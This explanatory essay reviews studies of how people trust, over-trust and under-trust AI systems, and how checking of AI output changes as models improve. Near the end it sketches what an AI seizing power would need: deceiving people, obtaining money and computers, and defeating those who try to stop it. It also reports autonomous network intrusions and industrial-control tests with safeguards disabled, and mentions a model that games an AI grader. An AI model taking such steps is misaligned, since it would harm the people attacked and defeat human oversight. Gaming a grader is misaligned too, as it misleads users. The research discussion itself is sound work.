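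In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, even though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Across all three models, people distinguished right from wrong answers 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with a single sentence giving the answer and a level of certainty.

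Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where a model's wording happened to match its internal confidence, to estimate what would happen if the two always matched. In those ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at spotting wrong answers. Their own final answers didn't improve, because knowing that an answer about physics is doubtful doesn't give you the right one, though it could be a reason to ask a physicist.

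### Inaccurate medical advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that patients had posted on a health forum, along with doctors' replies, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers. The researchers then ran three experiments with 100 people each. In one of them, participants rated answers without knowing who or what had written them:

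| Average rating | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfying (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Easy to understand (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Valid (share answering yes) | 95% | 87% | 81% |

People trusted the accurate AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers. They trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors', and the difference could easily be due to chance. So could all the differences in how willing people were to follow the advice. In another of the experiments, people guessing whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer were right about half the time.

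This is less alarming than it sounds, because the doctors were weak competition. They were volunteers on a forum, as Hedrih (2025) points out in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, and may have been trying to be helpful rather than thorough. Some of their answers were hurried notes with spelling mistakes. An AI answer counted as "inaccurate" if most of the physicians rated its accuracy "maybe" or worse, so the label covers doubtful answers as well as dangerous ones.

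Six other physicians, who didn't know the source of each answer, also found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors', so it was reasonable for participants to rate the two about equally. It is more worrying that they trusted accurate and inaccurate AI answers almost equally, with ratings only 0.2 points apart. They found both easy to understand, but clear writing is very weak evidence that advice is safe.

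The models of 2026 make far fewer medical mistakes than GPT-3 did, but there is no obvious reason why patients would be better at noticing the mistakes that remain.

### How people guess what else an AI can do

Inferring one ability from another usually works when judging people but is much less reliable when judging machines. People still do it with AI, and in at least one experiment they did it more with AI than with other people.

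In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues gave 203 online workers sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. The researchers had matched the AIs and the people to be about equally accurate on each topic.

Participants who got no feedback expected the other person to beat them by 0.8 questions out of 12, and the AI to beat them by 3. They also expected the AI's scores to vary less across topics than a person's. In reality, the AIs' scores varied about as much as people's. Kelly and colleagues call this mistaken expectation a "general intelligence" bias.

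The bias can cause distrust as well as overtrust. Some participants watched a weak AI score well below their expectations. After the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they were already underestimating it.

People also seem to assume that an AI will choose as a person would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

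*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much trust carries over from one task to the next. In the study, 240 people used a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. For every 10 points more accurate people thought it was at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. For example, someone who finished the first task believing the assistant was 80% accurate would begin the next expecting 12 to 16 points more than someone who finished believing it was 40% accurate.

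Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as a mistake, because a rational user would start afresh with each one. That seems too strict. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a good performance is a reason to expect a model to beat other models elsewhere. It is a much weaker reason to expect the model to be reliable elsewhere, because even the best model at a task such as planning a wedding could still be bad at it.

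None of these experiments tested whether seeing an AI prove a famous theorem makes people more willing to trust it with an unrelated task, such as preparing their taxes. The effect on trust could be larger than in the experiments, because the success is so impressive, or smaller, because people know that mathematicians aren't always good at tax returns.

### Why a stronger model can do worse

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how this habit could make a better model worse to use. A weak model might do only arithmetic, while a strong one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the strong model solve a multivariable problem will assume that it can also solve the easier single-variable ones.

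Suppose the user has 100 questions of each type. They give the weak model only the arithmetic, and it gets all 100 right. They give the strong model everything, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If each right answer is worth 1, the better choice depends on the cost of a wrong one:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Value of weak model | Value of strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 150 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
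| 5 | 100 | −300 |
| 99 | 100 | −9,700 |

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

People didn't change their minds for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so they don't assume that all questions are related. The researchers searched for pairs that did change people's minds, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when this would happen. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Failure on an easy question also seemed to lower people's expectations for a hard one, while success on an easy question had little effect.

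Some of the inferences were reasonable but wrong. For example, after people saw Llama 2 correctly work out an economic quantity, they became more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates to score how well people's expectations would match the results of eight models. For a person willing to use a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best match, at 0.569. For a person who requires 99% confidence because mistakes would be serious, GPT-4 had the worst match, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, at 0.392.

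The claim that stronger models can do worse where mistakes are costly comes from the second comparison, and the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means people would give it roughly a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, against about 61% for Alpaca. The difference is tiny and rests on predicted beliefs and a sample of 500 pairs of questions.

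The score also doesn't reward a model for making fewer mistakes, because it is a share of the best result possible for that model. The experiment suggests that people were no better at foreseeing GPT-4's failures than those of much weaker models. But GPT-4 answers more questions correctly than Alpaca, which leaves people fewer wrong answers to trust, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have been better off with Alpaca. All eight models are now years out of date, and people may have since learned more about where chatbots fail.

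### Do people know how much AI helps them?

Trust in AI also affects how people judge their own work. Daniela da Silva Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues ran two experiments in which about 500 people answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Half of them used ChatGPT. The researchers offered extra pay to people who judged their own performance accurately.

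Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. With ChatGPT that pattern disappeared, and people at all levels of performance overestimated their results. Those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI were more overconfident.

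Most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question. They often pasted the question in and accepted the reply, which gave them little evidence about whether it was right. People tend to rate themselves slightly above average even without AI, so ChatGPT may not have caused all of the overconfidence, though the extra pay should have discouraged boasting.

METR found something similar in its early-2025 trial, in which professional developers took 19% longer with AI. In that trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers chose 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without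 AI took about 119, and the developer came away thinking it had taken 80. (The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.)

METR (2025) was much more confident that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up work than that AI slows developers down. That was wise, because the slowdown soon seemed to disappear.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

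Developers' reluctance to work without AI probably biased these results downward. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

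The developers' belief that AI made them faster was wrong in early 2025 and probably right a year later, mostly because the tools had improved. If their trust had been well calibrated, it would have been much lower in early 2025 and risen as the tools improved.

### When people trust AI too little

Psychologists have also found that many people reject good advice from machines, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In studies of it, people stopped using simple prediction tools after seeing minor mistakes, and judged the tools more harshly than they would a human adviser. Biswas and colleagues note that this happened even when the algorithm was better than the alternative. Other studies found that people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. The result depends partly on the task, including whether people see it as objective or subjective.

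The medical-advice study also shows signs of aversion. People trusted the accurate AI answers more when Shekar and colleagues labeled them as written by a doctor than when they labeled them as written by AI. Three physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them as significantly less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six who didn't know saw no significant difference. These were different physicians, so the label may not fully explain why the two groups' ratings differed.

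*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors affect what people will pay to use an AI. In the study, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five went wrong. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and would earn 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram.

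| Errors in the demonstration | Average bid | Break-even bid if the tool did equally well again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the success rate times 50 cents. By that standard, people undervalued the tool in every group, and most when it was good. Going from one error to five should have lowered bids by 20 cents but lowered them by only 6. The low bids don't clearly show distrust, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their skill, and many people dislike gambling. But the bids don't show the sharp drop after a few mistakes that we would expect from algorithm aversion.

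Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because someone who fails at a simple task may seem likely to fail at others. The average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Easy errors did lower people's general opinion of AI slightly more. The paper suggests that users may not mind a tool with strange weaknesses if they can tell what those weaknesses are.

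### Does experience correct trust?

Experience makes people's trust in AI more accurate, but slowly and only partly. In Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment, people who saw the real scores after each set adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and then much more slowly. After 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people. They had noticed some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses but underestimated how uneven its abilities were.

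Biswas and colleagues compared people's learning with Bayes' rule, which gives the ideal way to revise a belief given new evidence. Suppose you think an assistant is 70% accurate, as firmly as if you had seen it get 7 out of 10 answers right. If it then gets one wrong, your estimate should fall to 7 out of 11, or about 64%. Participants revised their beliefs only about half as much as they should have, which in this example would leave them at about 67%. They relied mainly on these beliefs to decide whether to use the assistant, so learning slowly led them to use it too much on grammar and too little on pictures.

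This result is hard to reconcile with algorithm aversion, in which people overreact to a few errors. One possible reason is that by 2026 most people had used chatbots for years and weren't shocked to see one make a mistake. The researchers scripted the assistant's accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on which model they used, although people's starting expectations may change as real models improve.

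Without feedback, people may not correct misplaced trust at all. In the population quiz, participants didn't learn which answers were right, and those who received worse advice followed it just as often. They took the advice 57% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second. Many real uses of AI are closer to that quiz than to the experiments with feedback. A programmer finds out quickly when code crashes, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a lease clause is enforceable might not find out for years whether the answer was right.

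## Does better AI make misplaced trust more harmful or less?

Better AI makes fewer mistakes, but people may respond by checking it less and giving it more to do. Total harm can therefore go up or down, depending on the size of each change.

### How harm can rise while errors fall

A simple formula separates the parts:

harm = tasks handed over × error rate × share of errors missed × cost per error

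Suppose a company gives an AI 100 tasks. The AI gets 10% of them wrong and staff miss 20% of the errors, so two errors get through. The company then switches to an AI that gets only 2% wrong. Mistakes are now so rare that staff stop looking for them and miss 90%. On 100 tasks, 1.8 errors get through, so cutting the error rate by four-fifths has barely helped. If the company also gives the new AI five times as many tasks, nine errors get through.

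| Tasks | Error rate | Share of errors missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| 100 | 2% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 500 | 2% | 90% | 9 |
| 500 | 2% | 40% | 4 |
| 500 | 2% | 20% | 2 |
| 500 | 0.4% | 90% | 1.8 |

These numbers are invented, and the jump from 20% to 90% is deliberately pessimistic. Harm falls whenever the error rate shrinks by a larger factor than the product of the other three terms grows by. Staff can't miss more than 100% of the errors, so if they miss 20% now, that share can grow at most fivefold. A tenfold drop in the error rate would then at least halve the harm per task, provided each missed error does the same harm as before.

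Each error may do more harm, though, because people tend to give more important work to an assistant they trust, and a mistake in a contract does more harm than one in a memo.

How much the nine errors matter also depends on what would otherwise have happened to the extra 400 tasks. If nobody would have done them, the company gains 393 correctly finished tasks and seven more undetected errors. That is a good trade unless an undetected error does more than about 56 times as much harm as a correctly finished task does good. The trade would probably be fine for product descriptions and very bad for drug doses.

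If staff had done the 400 tasks themselves and got 5% wrong without noticing, they would have made 20 errors. Handing those tasks to the AI then cuts the company's total from 22 errors to nine, even though staff have almost stopped checking its work.

### Do people check less when the machine is better?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job leaves the operator to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Even a motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. The operator also gets out of practice, yet has to take over in the cases the machine can't handle.

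Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with a simple flight simulator. Volunteers did some tasks by hand while an automatic system dealt with faults on the gauges, and they had to step in when it missed one. They caught far fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept switching between high and low. But they monitored the system well when that was their only job. People stop checking a machine that behaves consistently when they have other work to do, as most people who use AI at work do.

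A 2014 review of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found the same trade-off. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked, but people did worse when it failed. The harm was greatest when the machine recommended or chose actions, as AI assistants do, instead of only presenting information. These experiments varied how much the machine did, not how accurate it was, so they are only partial evidence about better AI.

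Experiments on visual search come closer, because they vary how rare the target is. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images similar to X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People get worse at finding things as those things become rarer, but they can still miss fewer in total. In 1,000 images, the volunteers would have missed 35 out of 500 tools when tools were common and three out of ten when they were rare. If checking AI output works the same way, fewer errors would get through as the AI improves, unless people hand over more than ten times as much work.

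### The recruiters who made less effort

The best-known test with AI advice is Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so there was a right answer for each one. Recruiters received either no advice or advice from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew how accurate their AI was.

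| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Over 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent over 50% more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But they didn't click on significantly more sections of the applications.

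This experiment is weak evidence that better AI leads to worse decisions, though people often cite it as proof. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The weaker AI's advantage was larger on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were, but it was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

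In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. He also notes that the instructions said one system had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted to this wording instead of the accuracy.

Still, the averages give a rough idea of how many of the AI's errors recruiters missed. The better AI was wrong on 15 of every 100 applications, recruiters agreed with it on 74, and they were right on 74. Only one split fits all three figures:

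| Per 100 applications | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors | 25 | 15 |
| Errors the recruiter accepted | 1 | 7 |
| Good advice the recruiter rejected | 23 | 18 |

By this calculation, recruiters accepted about half of the better AI's errors and almost none of the weaker AI's. That would mean more errors got through with the better AI, even if the number of tasks stayed the same. But recruiters who were right only 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to have caught nearly every error the weaker AI made. A small inaccuracy in any of the averages would change that figure a lot, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

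Dell'Acqua's explanation holds even if recruiters are sensible and diligent. Suppose that a proper check always gives the right answer, but a recruiter finds it worth the effort only if the risk of error is above 10%. If the AI leaves the recruiter 80% sure, they will check, and the final decision will always be right. If a better AI leaves them 95% sure, they won't check, and 5% of decisions will be wrong. To the recruiter, the effort saved is worth more than the accuracy lost. Their employer may disagree, because it is harmed by bad hires but doesn't have to read the applications.

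### Mistakes outside the AI's range

People can catch an AI's mistakes more easily if they know which tasks it is bad at. The consultants in the experiment mentioned earlier lacked that knowledge. In that study, published in its final form as Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), researchers gave tasks to 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group in 2023 and let some of them use GPT-4.

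On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as coming up with ideas for a new shoe, consultants with AI finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work than those without it. The researchers also designed a business case that looked similar but was beyond the model. The spreadsheet suggested one answer, but details in the interview notes showed it was wrong. Consultants without AI got this case right about 84% of the time, and the rate for those with AI was 19 percentage points lower.

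The researchers chose that case because GPT-4 failed it, so the experiment doesn't show how often such cases come up at work. If one task in 20 were like it, the consultants would lose about one correct answer per 100 tasks, and might well accept that in order to work 25% faster. A current model would probably also solve the case. But consultants in 2023 couldn't tell which of two similar-looking tasks was safe to hand over, and better models change which tasks are safe without making them easier to identify.

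### Mistakes that look right

Errors also become harder to catch if they look like good answers. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. They marked each answer as correct, wrong or avoidant, and counted refusals and replies that didn't answer the question as avoidant.

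Larger models, and those trained further to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. But they avoided fewer questions, and often gave a plausible wrong answer where an older model would have given none. People who checked the answers frequently missed errors on hard questions.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for a level of difficulty low enough that people could rely on the model without checking, and mostly didn't find one. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92", then get it right when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". The earliest models failed at sums so often that nobody relied on them for arithmetic, so their failures did little damage.

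All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar faults in o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Those models are now old too, and hand-picked examples can't show how common a fault is. Today's leading models rarely get simple sums wrong, but they may still guess when they should say that they don't know, and there is recent data on this.

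### How often leading models guess

The AA-Omniscience benchmark tests models with factual questions on a broad range of topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either got wrong or declined to answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A rate of 59% means that the model gave wrong answers to 59% of those questions and declined the rest, not that 59% of all its answers were false.

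The last column below applies each rate to a hypothetical model that knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, to make the rates easier to compare.

| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 37 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and says the drop from 92% to 51% didn't reduce accuracy. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Gemini rates are from the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

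Newer models don't consistently guess more or less than older ones. OpenAI's rate nearly halved and then rose somewhat, though a change in the test version may explain part of that rise. Google's rate rose from 4% to 11% when it released a stronger model. The difference between the companies is much bigger than the changes within either company, which suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model and isn't an unavoidable result of making it more capable.

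A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on a September leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. But a model can guess less without knowing less. Gemini 4 Carbon came first on AA-Omniscience in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

The test covers short factual questions, so it can't show how often a model presents guesses as fact in a long report. It also doesn't measure whether users notice.

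### How often people follow wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured what people do when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. They call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

Their first experiment had 359 participants and used seven questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About two-thirds of participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some questions correctly and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others.

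People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 80% figure is less alarming than it sounds because most people who copied a wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway. People without the chatbot missed more than half of the questions. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, while right advice raised it by 25. Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it answered roughly 51% of questions correctly, compared with 46% for people without it. If people used it the same way whatever its accuracy, they would do as well with a chatbot that was right only 36% of the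 time as with no chatbot.

However, any adviser looks good on trick questions, because people do so badly on them without help. On questions people normally get right, wrong advice would do more harm and right advice would help less.

More worryingly, people with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Confidence didn't fall significantly among those who got more wrong answers from it. People who feel sure have little reason to look for a second opinion, so a wrong answer is also more likely to go unnoticed later. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related experiment in which people admitted ignorance less often after AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy.

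In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, these people got 33% of questions right, compared with 47% for people with no time limit. Under time pressure, those who used the chatbot regularly got 71% right when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. People in a hurry gain the most from good advice, but they are less able to find the right answer themselves when the advice is bad.

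### The case that better AI reduces harm

The evidence on checking can also support removing people from the process, although it is often presented as a reason to keep them closely involved. Recruiters with the 85% AI made most of their mistakes by rejecting good advice. Collins points out that if they had always followed the AI, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%. He thinks firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

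The instructions told the recruiters with the nearly perfect AI that its recommendations were almost always correct, and they had tried it on eight practice applications with feedback. They still overruled it about 15% of the time and were almost always wrong when they did. They lost far more accuracy this way than anyone lost by "falling asleep".

This argument works best where the AI has all the relevant information. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters to judge only mathematical ability, so they couldn't use knowledge an AI might lack, such as why the last person in the job quit. The argument also assumes that a company knows the AI is 85% accurate on the work at hand, which it can't learn from a benchmark score alone.

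Too little trust can also kill people. In 1997 a Korean Air jet flew into a hill near Guam's airport, and 228 people died. American investigators found that the pilots had made serious errors, but they also blamed the aviation authority for restricting a system that warns controllers when a plane is too low. The authority had restricted it because it gave so many false alarms. That system was far simpler than modern AI, but distrust could also kill patients if a hospital switched off an accurate warning tool because staff remembered an earlier, worse version.

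Better AI might also improve the checking, since a model doesn't get bored. In the example with nine undetected errors, a second model that caught 80% of what staff missed would reduce them to 1.8. AI checking is the most promising reason to expect harm to fall, because the checker would improve along with the system it checks.

How well this check works depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If the checker misunderstands the same things and catches only 20% of the missed errors, 7.2 still get through. Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work is a bad sign. So is Mowshowitz's (2026) complaint, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

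False alarms are another problem, and they make up a larger share of all alarms as errors become rarer. Suppose the checker looks at all 500 tasks, catches eight of the ten errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 490 correct tasks. It will raise about 32 alarms, of which 24 or 25 are false. Staff who find that three out of four alarms are false may start ignoring them, as the authority did at Guam.

### What reduces reliance on wrong answers?

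Paying people for correct answers and telling them when they are wrong is a fairly effective way to get them to reject an AI's mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92% compared with 88%, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Immediate feedback also requires someone who knows the right answer, and people mostly ask an AI questions they can't answer themselves.

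Another method is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this, as well as making people wait for the advice and making them ask for it. Together, the three measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation did. People disliked the versions that worked best, and the measures mainly helped those who enjoy thinking hard.

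Committing first also takes time, and removes much of the benefit of using an AI for tasks like drafting a report. People can still defer to the advice after committing. In the population quiz described earlier, they always answered before they saw the advice, but still switched more than half the time when it contradicted them. People who have committed to a wrong answer may also defend it against good advice.

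Planting known errors is common in airport security, where software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. This gives screeners something to find and measures how often they miss it. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people detect rare ones afterwards. The drawback is more false alarms, because people who expect to find something report it more readily.

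A company could do the same with AI output. In the example of 500 tasks with ten real errors, it might plant 25 more. If that cut the share of errors that staff miss from 90% to 50%, five real errors would get through instead of nine. Somebody would have to write 25 realistic errors and remove every one before the work went out. Staff might also learn to spot planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones, which are often stranger.

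A little training in using AI can backfire. Some of the consultants in the 2023 experiment got a short introduction to using GPT-4 well. On the case that was beyond the model, about 60% of them reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those who had GPT-4 but no introduction. The training may have made them more confident in the tool without teaching them where it fails.

Dell'Acqua suggests that a firm might sometimes get better results from a less accurate AI, because people stay more attentive when using it. By his own figures, though, recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 more seconds on each application, for a gain in correct decisions that may not be real. Developers could instead keep the model accurate and train it to flag uncertain cases rather than guess, so people know which ones to check. But the model would then sometimes withhold a guess that would have been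 right.

All of these measures take more work per error caught as AI improves. If a careful check takes ten minutes and always finds the error, catching one takes about 100 minutes when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and more than eight hours when it is wrong 2% of the time. It makes sense to stop checking restaurant menus long before errors become that rare, but eight hours of an engineer's time is a small expense for catching an error in a bridge design. An engineering firm may therefore be wrong to cut back on checking because the AI has become so reliable.

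## Can AI do great harm without general intelligence?

An undetected error in a contract or a bridge design does limited damage. Some people worry about something much worse, such as an AI that starts a war or takes power from humanity. Others find it reassuring that today's AI isn't generally intelligent, because they doubt a system with such large weaknesses could do that much harm.

### The reassuring argument

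The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016) made an early version of this argument in the Financial Times. He rejected Elon Musk's claim that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", arguing that the machines that had beaten the best humans at chess and on a quiz show were still computers, with the limits of all computers. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) complained that the media had turned a sober open letter about AI research into doomsday scenarios. They also noted that more serious warnings relied on the idea of a "singularity", in which machines improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence.

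The argument runs roughly like this:

- To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to make plans, adapt them when something goes wrong, and defeat people who try to stop it.
- Only a generally intelligent system can do all of that well enough.
- Today's AI isn't generally intelligent.
- Therefore today's AI can't cause a catastrophe.

An AI would probably need a broad range of abilities to seize power. It would have to get money and computers, deceive people, keep its hardware running and notice when someone had caught on. If it were very bad at any one of these, people could probably stop it, just as anyone could have unplugged the chess computer Deep Blue.

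Whether today's AI is generally intelligent depends heavily on the definition, as the dispute over Chen and colleagues' article showed. Even if it isn't, it follows that AI can't do great harm only if catastrophes require planning, adapting and defeating people, and if only general intelligence can do those things. Both claims have serious exceptions.

### Harm from one strong ability

Hacking is the clearest test of whether AI can plan and adapt in one field. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that this British government body built to be harder than any it had used before. Its earlier networks contained a deliberate weak path for the AI to find. Zero Energy had none, and it took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest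 cyber test in five hours*, who gives these results:

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help. They tested their own ideas by experiment, and wrote new tools or fixed broken ones along the way. Models had not done this on the institute's earlier networks, and it is hard to describe without the words "plan" and "adapt".

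The conditions favoured the models, though. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the result doesn't show that anyone could use the public version to break into a real company's network. A security team might have noticed the intrusion within an hour and shut the model out. The test therefore provides a lot of evidence about how well the models plan and adapt, but almost none about whether they can overcome people defending the network.

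Twelve successes out of twelve is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78% on this network would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. All the runs used the same network with the same setup error, so they provide little evidence about how success would vary between companies.

Other tests also found strong but incomplete hacking ability. The security company Irregular runs one that covers whole attacks, including recovery from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for that model, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate set of challenges to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those rated Hard and none rated Elite.

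Hacking can also have physical effects. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI agents in an isolated laboratory of industrial control systems. The agents met every objective in eight scenarios, worked around obstacles, and moved physical equipment.

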